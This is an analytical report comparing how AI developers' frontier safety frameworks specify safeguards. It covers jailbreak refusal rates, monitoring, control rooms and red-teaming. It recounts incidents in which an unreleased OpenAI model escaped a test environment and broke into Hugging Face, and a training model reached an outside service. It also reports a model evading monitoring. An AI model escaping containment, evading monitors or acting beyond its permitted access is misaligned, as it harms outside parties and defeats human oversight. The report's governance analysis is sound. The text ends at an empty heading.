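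In a separate incident in July, another unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports, from an account by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The framework did little to prevent this because it ties loss-of-control safeguards for High cyber models to large-scale internal deployment, and this was a research model in an internal evaluation.

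On 18 August, OpenAI acknowledged that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company promised to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across both training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite already in progress. By then, OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by trial and reward.

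OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. On 1 September, it designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level for any ability. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced the designation, also concluded that the model's safeguards were already sufficient for release. Astra was therefore never officially at the Critical level without safeguards that OpenAI considered sufficient. OpenAI released the model two days after the announcement as GPT-6 Astra.

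The announcement also contains the closest thing to a Critical standard that OpenAI had published by then. Safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended critical systems, or from carrying out complete attacks on well-defended targets. They must also "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions by the model itself. These outcome standards identify the harm much more clearly than "sufficiently minimize the risk" does, but they give no figures for "robustly" or "rapidly".

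### Which safeguards came with numbers

OpenAI published a good deal about Astra's safeguards between August and November, including several figures. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model, was rated High for cybersecurity and appears in several of the comparisons below.

| Safeguard or test | What OpenAI reported | When |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts from monitoring of research work | An aim of 30 minutes once monitoring has surfaced a concern | 18 August |
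| Refusal of forbidden cyber requests under jailbreak attempts | 91.5%, against 59% for Sol | 1 September |
| Trap tests, in which a model could attack surrounding systems instead of solving a hard task | No attempts, against 56% of tests for Sol, with production safeguards off | 1 September |
| Limited access to advanced cyber abilities | No figure; a "small group of alpha testers" first, then wider defensive use | 1 September |
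| Simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks | Roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol | 3 September |
| Encrypted checkpoints, stricter isolation, and alignment tests that can block internal use | No figure | 3 September |
| Stopping a model in OpenAI's research systems | Within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene | November |

The 91.5% refusal rate is a big improvement, since the share of requests that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. Refusals are also only one layer of protection, as OpenAI runs separate classifiers and investigates accounts. But OpenAI's procedure calls for an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, and its announcement doesn't include the threshold or how far Astra exceeded it. If the next model refused only 80% of the same requests, OpenAI would not have broken any commitment in the framework.

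The trap test result is encouraging, but how much so depends on the number of tests OpenAI ran, which the announcement omits. If 20 independent tests produced no attempts, the true rate of attempts could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. With 2,000 such tests, the upper limit would be about 0.15%. Even then, the result would apply only to situations resembling the tests.

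The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes the central system the company uses to track and stop models in its research infrastructure. It is the most precisely specified safeguard in the table, because OpenAI states when the 35 seconds begin and what must have happened by the end of them. However, it covers only the last step, after the decision to intervene. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a case from 20 September in which a model in training reached an outside service. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work. Most of that delay came before anyone triggered the stop.

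OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied Astra's release, reported that the company was monitoring all external use of Astra with tools. It also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to. OpenAI stressed that this evidence came largely from adversarial tests, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Still, a safeguard can become less reliable from one model to the next while its description in a framework stays the same. Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. In August, OpenAI said it used roughly 20% as much as the work being monitored, which gives a company under commercial pressure a reason to cut back on monitoring if nothing requires it.

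### November's overview and the missing revision

OpenAI gave a fuller account of its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. The document divides a model's life into three stages, and a model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust the model's alignment. It trains frontier models without an internet connection, 日本時事新聞 reported, and monitors everything they produce. A model must pass tests of its alignment and of how easy it is to monitor before employees can use it in their normal work. OpenAI also applies the same classifiers against cyber and biological misuse as it does for the public. Outside testers examine the most capable models before public release, and OpenAI adds investigations across accounts after release.

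The overview is considerably more specific than the framework about safeguards during development. It includes an internet cut-off during training, which applies before evaluation of the model is complete. But like Amazon's appendix, the overview describes current practices, which OpenAI could change without amending its framework.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has finished its rewrite. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said the company was "working on a framework to codify these practices". On 17 November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still used the High and Critical levels, though a new version could keep those names. Until OpenAI publishes a new version, it should be held to the April 2025 text, which has no list of safeguards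 for the level Astra has reached.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, is the company's official framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. Its top tiers for cyber and biological risk closely match the Critical thresholds, but it doesn't assign particular safeguards to any tier. OpenAI writes that it "implements appropriate safety mitigations" and tailors them "as appropriate". For security, it gives a "non-exhaustive list" that includes encryption, multi-party approval and limits on how fast anyone can query unreleased models. OpenAI says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. The framework that California can most clearly enforce is therefore vaguer about misuse safeguards than the one OpenAI wrote voluntarily.

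### Google DeepMind's recommended security levels

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, is more specific than OpenAI's framework about how strong security should be. Google DeepMind assigns a RAND security level (SL) to each of its capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. The company recommends security roughly in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation. It recommends SL3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI research and SL4 for one that could fully automate the work of Google's AI research teams. Anthropic has also used RAND's levels to describe its security.

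When a framework names a RAND level, readers can see whether the developer has chosen weak security. SL2 is meant to stop professional but opportunistic attackers, while SL3 covers organised crime groups and insiders. Google DeepMind recommends SL2 for a model that could help build a biological weapon, which is lower than the level Microsoft's wording implies for a comparable model. Google DeepMind presumably recommends higher levels for models capable of AI research because a thief could use them to build other dangerous models.

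These levels are recommendations, not requirements. Google DeepMind says the whole industry should adopt them as a minimum, because one developer's security achieves much less if others don't match it. This is true, since a thief will go to the least protected company, but it also leaves room for Google DeepMind to fall below its own recommendation if its competitors do. In version 2.0, from February 2025, the company explained that it meant the principles behind RAND's levels, not the specific measures RAND lists for each. Google DeepMind could therefore lack a control on RAND's list and still meet the level.

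For misuse, version 3.0 states that safeguards "may include" further safety training, monitoring, moderation of accounts, detection and patching of jailbreaks, user verification and bug bounties, but none of these is compulsory. Google DeepMind does firmly commit to building a safety case for a model that has reached a threshold, and to making the model generally available only after a governance body has found the case adequate. Version 3.0 extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach the thresholds for AI research, which goes further than OpenAI's treatment of High self-improvement. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison on the forum LessWrong, quotes Google DeepMind as leaving the response plan to "appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" three internal councils, wording that makes even the list of reviewers optional.

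Google DeepMind is most tentative about loss of control, and describes its approach there as exploratory. It is concerned that a model could understand its situation and act stealthily enough to undermine human control. The first safeguard it proposes is automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. If a model became able to evade this monitoring, further safeguards might be warranted, and Google DeepMind says it is still researching what these would be. OpenAI's tests of Astra suggest that models may soon have this ability. Google DeepMind issued three versions of its framework in the sixteen months to September 2025, so a later version may well differ on any of these points.

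### What an optional list is worth

A company can break a commitment, but not a list of measures it may use. Listing fifty optional measures restricts the company no more than listing five, although the longer list looks more reassuring.

Companies have fair reasons to list measures they may apply without committing to each one. A safeguard that suits a public chatbot may make no sense for a model used by ten vetted laboratories, and a promise to apply it everywhere could divert effort from more useful work. A company can keep most of this flexibility while promising to use at least one listed measure for each kind of threat, or to explain publicly why it left one out. The EU Code similarly requires signatories to replace any security control they skip with an equally effective one.

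Even without such a promise, an optional list shows which protections a company knows about and considers relevant. This makes it harder for the company to argue later that a missing safeguard had never occurred to it. Readers can also compare the list with what the company publishes about each model. Astra's launch, for example, included measures under all three of OpenAI's misuse claims: refusal training, usage monitoring, and restricted access to the most dangerous abilities. But the tests in OpenAI's appendix include how much effort attackers need to succeed and how quickly the company patches a new jailbreak. The 1 September announcement gave no figure for either, though it described red-teaming and a response team working around the clock. OpenAI left fuller results to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), where readers can look for both figures.

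## Anthropic: from lists of controls to arguments for safety

Anthropic's safety framework originally listed measures the company had to use, whereas OpenAI and Google DeepMind list measures they may use. Anthropic gradually moved its lists out of the framework. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was the first safety framework any company published, and Anthropic issued nine versions of it between September 2023 and July 2026. The latest version still names some safeguards, but for the most dangerous models it relies mainly on a "strong argument" that the risk is under control.

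### From Version 1.0 to Version 3.0

In Version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) promised "a concrete framework for managing these risks". It defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and listed the controls that each level required. Its rules for testing were also specific. For instance, Anthropic had to evaluate its models every three months and keep a sixfold safety buffer as it scaled them up.

This precision allowed Anthropic to catch its own breaches. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) reported that in the first year it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible for the three-day delay. It then extended the interval between evaluations to six months and replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates.

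Anthropic changed its safeguard requirements in the same way in October 2024. Version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the central promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels". But Anthropic rewrote the requirements for ASL-3, the level for models that could help people with basic technical training build weapons. Its changelog describes the new requirements as "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused".

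On the day Version 2.0 took effect, Anthropic published a long, detailed account of its planned ASL-3 safeguards on its policy page, outside the policy itself. Several employees would have to authorise access to model weights, and anyone seeking access would need a hardware device and a written justification. Staff computers would run only approved software. Anthropic would plant fake model weights to expose intruders and sweep its offices for surveillance equipment. It planned four layers of protection against misuse: access controls, real-time filters, slower and more thorough monitoring, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks.

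Most of these are named measures, as specific as those in Amazon's appendix. However, Anthropic called them "non-binding descriptions", so it would not have broken a promise if it had never planted the fake weights.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) specifies some safeguards as measures and others as required results. For ASL-2, the lower level, it lists measures such as published model cards, automated detection of misuse, a bug bounty for jailbreaks and security reviews of suppliers. For ASL-3, it requires protections that are robust to persistent attempts at misuse, and weights that are "highly protected against non-state attackers". For ASL-4, which would apply to models that could substantially help a state weapons programme, Anthropic promised more information "in a future update".

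Version 2.2 also shows how a company can narrow an outcome standard without changing its main wording. The previous text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, along with any insider whom a state had compromised. It argued that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to lead to a weapon than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The argument is reasonable, but a reader who saw only the main wording, "highly protected," would not have noticed the change.

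The table compares how four versions describe safeguards. Anthropic's own summaries supply the wording for the first two.

| Version | Wording | Kind of requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | "specific lists of required controls" | Named measures |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | "we still require passing intensive red-teaming", for generally available systems | A compulsory test, with no pass mark in the summary |
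| 2.2 (May 2025) | "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question" | An outcome standard |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking" | An outcome that a developer should demonstrate by argument |

The later wording may be at least as demanding, since installing every control on a list doesn't guarantee the result. But "reliably, sustainably" is open to interpretation. A jailbreak that works once in twenty attempts, or that Anthropic patches after two days, would not clearly refute the claim.

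Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had already started to require arguments. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it replaced the whole policy, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that such decisions now required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

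Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) applied this approach to every threshold. It stopped listing controls for future models because Anthropic had found such lists "overly rigid". Earlier versions had committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 instead separated what Anthropic planned to do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, the world could end up less safe.

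### The three columns

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, keeps the three-column table introduced in Version 3.0. The left column describes four thresholds: help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The middle column summarises Anthropic's own plans. The right column contains its recommendations for all frontier developers, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" on its own.

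The middle column often uses "we will", but according to a footnote, the column only summarises commitments made elsewhere in the policy and in related documents. One of those documents is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals "are not hard commitments". So "we will" in the table can describe a goal that Anthropic is free to change.

Every recommendation in the right column starts from the same standard, that a frontier developer "should make a strong argument" that a certain kind of catastrophe will not happen or become significantly more likely. The safeguards follow, introduced by phrases such as "this will likely require". A strong argument of this kind is essentially a safety case. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment, and says third parties should ultimately decide.

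For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the company's own risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, need to approve it only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. Outside reviewers can publish their disagreement but can't block a release.

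In an appendix, Anthropic does commit to the strong-argument standard in one situation. If it is about to develop a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay development and deployment as needed to meet the standard. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such arguments, it will match their overall risk reduction, again delaying if necessary. Neither commitment covers what may be the most likely situation, in which a competitor with weaker safeguards is close behind, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even then.

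Between February and July 2026, Anthropic revised the automated-research threshold twice and the novel-weapons threshold once, but left its own plans for those thresholds unchanged. The automated-research threshold is now quite detailed, but the safeguards have no comparable definitions. Anthropic considers the threshold met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, so ordinary progress is ninefold and progress at double the pace would be about 81-fold (9 × 9).

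### Known chemical and biological weapons

In the row on known types of weapons, Anthropic plans to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections. It lists several of them, some more precisely than others.

| Phrase in Anthropic's plan | Kind | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| "classifier guards" | Named measure | Whether a filter blocks certain requests, though the row doesn't specify which services it covers |
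| "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" | Comparison with an earlier baseline | Nothing, without a score for the original filters and a shared test |
| "access controls for trusted users" | Named measure | Whether Anthropic vets users before exempting them from the filters, but the row gives no criteria |
| "red-teaming, bug bounties, and threat intelligence" | Named measures | Whether a public bounty exists; the rest depends on Anthropic's reports |
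| "a number of noteworthy security controls" | Unspecified | Nothing |

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic trains using written rules about permitted and prohibited content. Using them as a baseline makes some sense because it discourages Anthropic from quietly weakening its protections and doesn't require anyone to agree first on how robust a filter should be.

But attackers improve too. Suppose the original filters stopped 95% of attacks at launch but would stop only 70% today, because people have learned how to get past them. A new filter that stops 80% of today's attacks would be more robust than the original filters are now, but attackers would succeed four times as often as they did at launch. The policy doesn't specify whether to compare the new filter with the original filters' performance at launch or today. In the Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says it will maintain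 the "rigor" of its protections but can't assure "a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". This suggests that it would consider the 80% filter good enough.

"Noteworthy security controls" is the vaguest phrase in the row. A reader can look up controls in the announcement of the ASL-3 protections, which the policy links to, or in the non-binding list from 2024, but Anthropic hasn't committed to keeping any particular one. It says that "specifics may change" as long as its measures remain at least as robust.

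The protections against theft in the industry column are surprisingly modest. The strong argument must cover stolen weights, but the likely measures are "precautions against opportunistic theft", such as central control over software updates. In Version 2.2, the lower level, ASL-2, was meant to stop most opportunistic attackers, while a model with this ability needed ASL-3 security. Anthropic says it will keep its own ASL-3 protections, so its plan seems stronger than its recommendation to everyone else.

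For novel weapons, Anthropic plans weaker measures than it recommends. It plans to apply protections "at least as strong as" those of ASL-3 to more topics and to advise policymakers about the most worrying threats. It recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", enough to withstand well-resourced attackers. For misaligned models, Anthropic promises only to describe its models' behaviour, its monitoring and the level of risk, and its plan includes no safeguards. The measures that might restrain such a model, including code review and limits on its access, appear only among the recommendations.

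### Automated research

The automated-research row contains Anthropic's longest plan, and two of the plan's five items include named measures. Anthropic will keep central logs of "all critical AI-development activities" and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or models. It will also publish Risk Reports and submit them to at least one outside reviewer. An auditor could confirm that the logs exist, but Anthropic decides which activities are critical.

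Another item requires Anthropic's internal red-teaming to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounties combined. This comparison is more useful than the one with the original classifiers, because both groups of attackers can attempt the same tasks at about the same time.

The other two items are harder to assess. Anthropic will carry out "systematic alignment assessments" using interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, but the plan doesn't specify what result would be acceptable. Anthropic will also complete "moonshot R&D for security" projects to explore ways of resisting the world's best-resourced attackers. A project could meet that description even if its idea turned out not to work.

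The recommendations that accompany this plan are stricter about whom the safeguards must stop. They again call for security at around SL4, and for controls that would prevent even the chief executive from using the company's models to cause a catastrophe. They also warn that models might manipulate the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic's plan addresses some of the same dangers but doesn't promise that its protections will be strong enough.

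### The Roadmap and the Risk Reports

Since Version 3.0, Anthropic has put most of the detail about its safeguards in two other kinds of document. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets dated goals for future work, and Risk Reports describe the safeguards in place and assess how well they work.

The red-teaming goal shows the Roadmap at its best. According to *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic set it in February 2026 with a deadline of 1 January 2027. The company wanted an internal method that could find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as its bug bounty participants could collectively. The method would succeed if its findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than theirs, which Anthropic would decide in a report it wrote itself.

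Anthropic met the goal on 6 October. It compared an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September. Across eight bounty questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairs and matched it in the other. The system took one or two days, while the bounties took weeks or months.

This is an impressive result, and the account of it is much more precise than the original goal. But an automated system that beats the best submission may not match the participants' collective abilities, because hundreds of people might find many different jailbreaks that it would miss, even if its best attack was stronger than any of theirs. The figures also measure how good the red team is at finding weaknesses, which helps Anthropic, but they don't show how many weaknesses remained in the safeguards after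 Anthropic had acted on the findings.

Anthropic was more flexible with other goals. In May, it postponed the first phase of a project on highly secure research environments from 15 May to 30 September, to concentrate on broader security improvements. It later said it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal but had not focused on the physical security controls. In October, it retired a goal about keeping its models in line with Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how they should behave. It had stopped routinely running one of the planned checks on training data because the check found nothing that other reviews had missed. These may well have been good decisions. Anthropic keeps an archive of its old goals, so readers can see the changes and the reasons for them.

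Risk Reports come closer to creating obligations than system cards do. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months. Each report must describe the safeguards on the models it covers and discuss how well they work. Anthropic must then keep its practices in line with that description or "report noteworthy changes and deviations". It can still drop a safeguard, but it has to tell the public if the change is noteworthy, usually in the next report.

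Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows how much detail this can produce. Its appendix on internal monitoring covers evaluations of the monitoring, protection of model weights, isolated training environments, code reviews and filters that block a model's actions. Anthropic also disclosed a serious gap. The company had left its bioweapon filters off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic downgraded a judgement from its February report as a result.

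A reader could not have learned this from the policy's promise to maintain "classifier guards", which doesn't specify whether contractors' conversations need them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes the Roadmap and Risk Reports as valuable for transparency but notes that they still largely rely on self-reporting.

### The threshold met in November 2026

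In an investor prospectus filed with the US securities regulator on 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met the automated-research threshold. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the policy counts a doubling of progress that Anthropic either observes or expects.

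The evidence on whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold had been close for months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already done so. Zinner reported that METR used Anthropic's private figures to calculate a 1.97-fold speed-up in progress, just short of the required doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

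Under Version 3.4, meeting the threshold made the five-part plan relevant, but it did not require Anthropic to stop development or reach a particular level of security. The policy also sets no deadline for completing the plan. In the Roadmap, Anthropic had said it expected to finish most of the work by the time it met the threshold.

| Item in Anthropic's plan | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
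| "Moonshot" security projects | Anthropic had built prototypes for both projects, with little work on physical security |
| Central logs of AI development, analysed by AI | Unfinished, with a target of 1 January 2027 |
| Systematic alignment assessments | Continuing, although Anthropic had retired the related Roadmap goal |
| Red-teaming better than the bug bounties | Completed on 6 October |
| Risk Reports with outside review | Anthropic had published the August report, and METR had reviewed its section on automated research |

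The unfinished logging matters most because it is Anthropic's main planned safeguard against AI systems or employees interfering with research that people can no longer follow closely. As of 24 November, two weeks after Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, the Roadmap still described automated research as plausible "as soon as early 2027".

Two of the policy's other rules apply less clearly. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. But Anthropic declared the threshold met because of its expected rate of progress, without identifying a model that had crossed it. Anthropic's promise to delay development if it is clearly in the lead also covers a highly capable model that it "will imminently develop". Whether that promise applies now depends on how soon Anthropic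 expects such a model and how far behind it believes its competitors are. In the prospectus, Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further.

Version 2.2 was stricter about models that could dramatically accelerate AI development. It required at least ASL-4 security for them, which would protect the weights against theft by states. Anthropic had not yet specified the ASL-4 measures, so an outsider would have struggled to check compliance, but Anthropic could not have complied without some defence against state attackers. Version 3.4 only recommends protection at that level.

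On 30 November, Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The table in Version 3.4 has no row for cyberattacks, so it does not specify which safeguards Anthropic must add or what they must achieve. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

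## Meta and xAI: stated outcomes with few named measures

Meta and xAI have never published long lists of required controls like the one Anthropic started with. Meta describes in detail the catastrophes it wants to prevent, while for about ten months xAI set maximum scores for its models on two tests. Both companies replaced their 2025 frameworks in 2026, but both remain much less exact about safeguards. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the overall safety ranking and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

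### The catastrophes Meta describes

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, from 2025, was already built around "a set of catastrophic outcomes". Meta replaced it with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 7 April 2026. Meta called the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous" and announced it alongside a safety report on its model Muse Spark.

The new framework lists eight outcomes and describes twelve threat scenarios, which are ways a model could help cause those outcomes. An outcome qualifies only if it is plausible, catastrophic, impossible today without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or irreversible.

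| Area | Outcomes Meta wants to prevent | Example of a threat scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Cheaper or easier attacks that cause mass casualties or major financial loss; automated exploitation of critical unknown flaws; fraud on a very large scale | A model finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take an expert team at least a month to find |
| Chemical and biological | Known medium-impact weapons in the hands of people with low or moderate skill; high-impact weapons in the hands of skilled groups; new biological weapons | A small, low-skilled cell becomes able to carry out complex laboratory work |
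| Loss of control | Meta can no longer evaluate a model's safety before deployment, or monitor its behaviour afterwards | A model disables or corrupts the systems that monitor it |

Some of the tests for these scenarios are equally specific. In cybersecurity, Meta starts with simple hacking challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves at least 75% of the challenges in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high risk and won't deploy it until harder tests are complete. Meta would confirm the rating if, for example, the model completed a full attack on a realistic corporate network without triggering any alerts.

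Meta also explains how it would recognise that AI progress was speeding up substantially. Models would have to reach the top of at least two recent benchmarks in each of several fields, within six months of each benchmark's publication. An outsider could check much of this from public results.

### Meta's safeguards at each risk level

Meta rates a model before applying safeguards, and the rating determines what it must do next.

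| Risk level | Definition | Protection of the weights | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model could not "substantially contribute" to any threat scenario | Depends on how Meta deploys the model | None specific to these catastrophes |
| High | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario | "heightened access controls to model weights and security protections" | Meta has validated "sufficient mitigations" that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
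| Critical | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could "uniquely enable" one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | "heightened access controls to model weights", to prevent theft and tampering "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable" | The same condition for deployment; for development, catastrophic risks must be "within acceptable levels" |

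Although Meta measures software flaws in months of expert work, its access limits are vague. It promises only to "initiate protocols" and doesn't specify who would keep access to a critical model, how many people that would be, or what they would need to log in. The exception for cost and feasibility appears at the critical level but not at the high level. Read literally, this means Meta could reject a control as commercially impractical for its most dangerous models but not for less dangerous ones, which it probably didn't intend.

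Meta's requirement to reduce the risk to moderate is a binding outcome standard, much like Microsoft's rule that a model must rate low or medium with its safeguards on. A model's risk is moderate if the model couldn't substantially contribute to a scenario, and Meta defines a substantial contribution as "a material factor" in the outcome. Meta's Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether the safeguards have achieved this. Meta describes the harm quite specifically, but the standard for the safeguards depends on what either executive considers "material".

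Meta's change log records that the measure for critical models went from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". This may be a smaller retreat than it appears. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained that Meta had to stop only if it couldn't mitigate the risk and the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Under the 2026 version, Meta can continue developing a critical model only after reducing the risk. That version also describes the necessary access restrictions as "functionally incompatible with continued active development", so it seems Meta would still have to pause. It also covers more models, because a model no longer has to be essential to a catastrophe to reach the upper levels. However, outsiders could have recognised a failure to stop more easily than they could judge whether risks are "within acceptable levels".

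The same critique called Meta's 2025 commitments "very high-level" and its safeguards "not promising". The first criticism still applies to most of the 2026 text. For biological and chemical risks, safeguards "may include" refusal training and systems that block dangerous outputs. For cyberattacks, Meta lists classifiers, strict rate limits, identity controls and logging as examples. Its plans for loss of control consist mostly of research, including work on safety cases for models that don't exist yet.

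The clearest exception is LlamaFirewall, an open-source tool that Meta says it uses against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions take control of a model. Outsiders can inspect the tool's code. But it mainly protects users from attackers, and does less to stop users who are trying to build a weapon.

Meta is more precise about the attackers its safeguards must withstand. It assumes attackers will use the best available jailbreaks on a model that is available only through Meta's services. If the model's weights can be downloaded, Meta assumes attackers can also retrain it, which can remove its refusals.

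### Four versions of xAI's framework

xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) came out in February 2025 and applied only to future models. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) followed in August, three months later than the company had promised. In December, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) adapted the policy to California's SB 53. The current version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June 2026. The company now also operates under the name SpaceXAI.

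| | February 2025 draft | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse pass mark | "X%" on six tests, with example figures | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | Unchanged | None |
| Honesty pass mark | "X%", for example lying less than 50% of the time | Dishonest less than 1 time in 2 | Unchanged | None |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Unchanged | California's definition, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | No figure |
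| Misuse safeguards | Refusal training, filters and "circuit breakers" that interrupt dangerous outputs, all optional | Safety training, system prompts and filters | Unchanged | The same three, "as appropriate" |
| Protection against theft | A plan to stop "a motivated non-state actor" | A claim to have done so | The same claim, plus three named controls | Named controls and outside standards, without the claim |

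The August version had fewer figures than the draft but made two of them definite. It also dropped the statement that safeguards were adequate "only if" the model's scores stayed within the thresholds. Other promises became weaker too. In the draft, xAI said it would have internal and external testers attack its safeguards, and would immediately notify law enforcement of an imminent threat. In August, it promised to "continually evaluate" robustness, and said it "may notify" law enforcement if it decided this was warranted.

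The August version was unusually clear about what xAI's filters should block for biological and chemical weapons. It listed five steps, covering planning, evading supply controls, obtaining dangerous materials, understanding how to alter pathogens, and laboratory methods. A tester could have written prompts for each step and checked whether the filters caught them. The June 2026 version drops the list. It commits xAI to "appropriate measures" to keep risks acceptable and introduces examples with "xAI may".

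xAI's security wording changed in a different way. In August 2025, the company said it had "appropriate information security standards", good enough to stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical information about its models. This was more informative than "appropriate" alone because it identified an attacker. However, xAI named no controls against intruders and offered no evidence. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a 2025 post from the blog AI Lab Watch, found the claim implausible, partly because an outside attacker could work through an insider. The post noted that, a week after xAI made the claim, chief executive Elon Musk accused an engineer of taking the company's entire code repository. Code is different from model weights, so this doesn't disprove the claim, but it is hardly reassuring about insiders.

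The December version added encryption of the weights, access based on employees' roles, and real-time monitoring for unauthorised transfers. The June version also refers to NIST 800-171, a US government catalogue of security requirements, and to SOC 2 Type II reports, in which an auditor examines how well controls worked over a period. These additions give outsiders more to check. But xAI no longer claims that its security would stop a particular kind of attacker. It promises to keep a "documented Security Goal" that identifies the attackers it is defending against, but does not commit to publishing it.

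### What xAI's pass marks allowed

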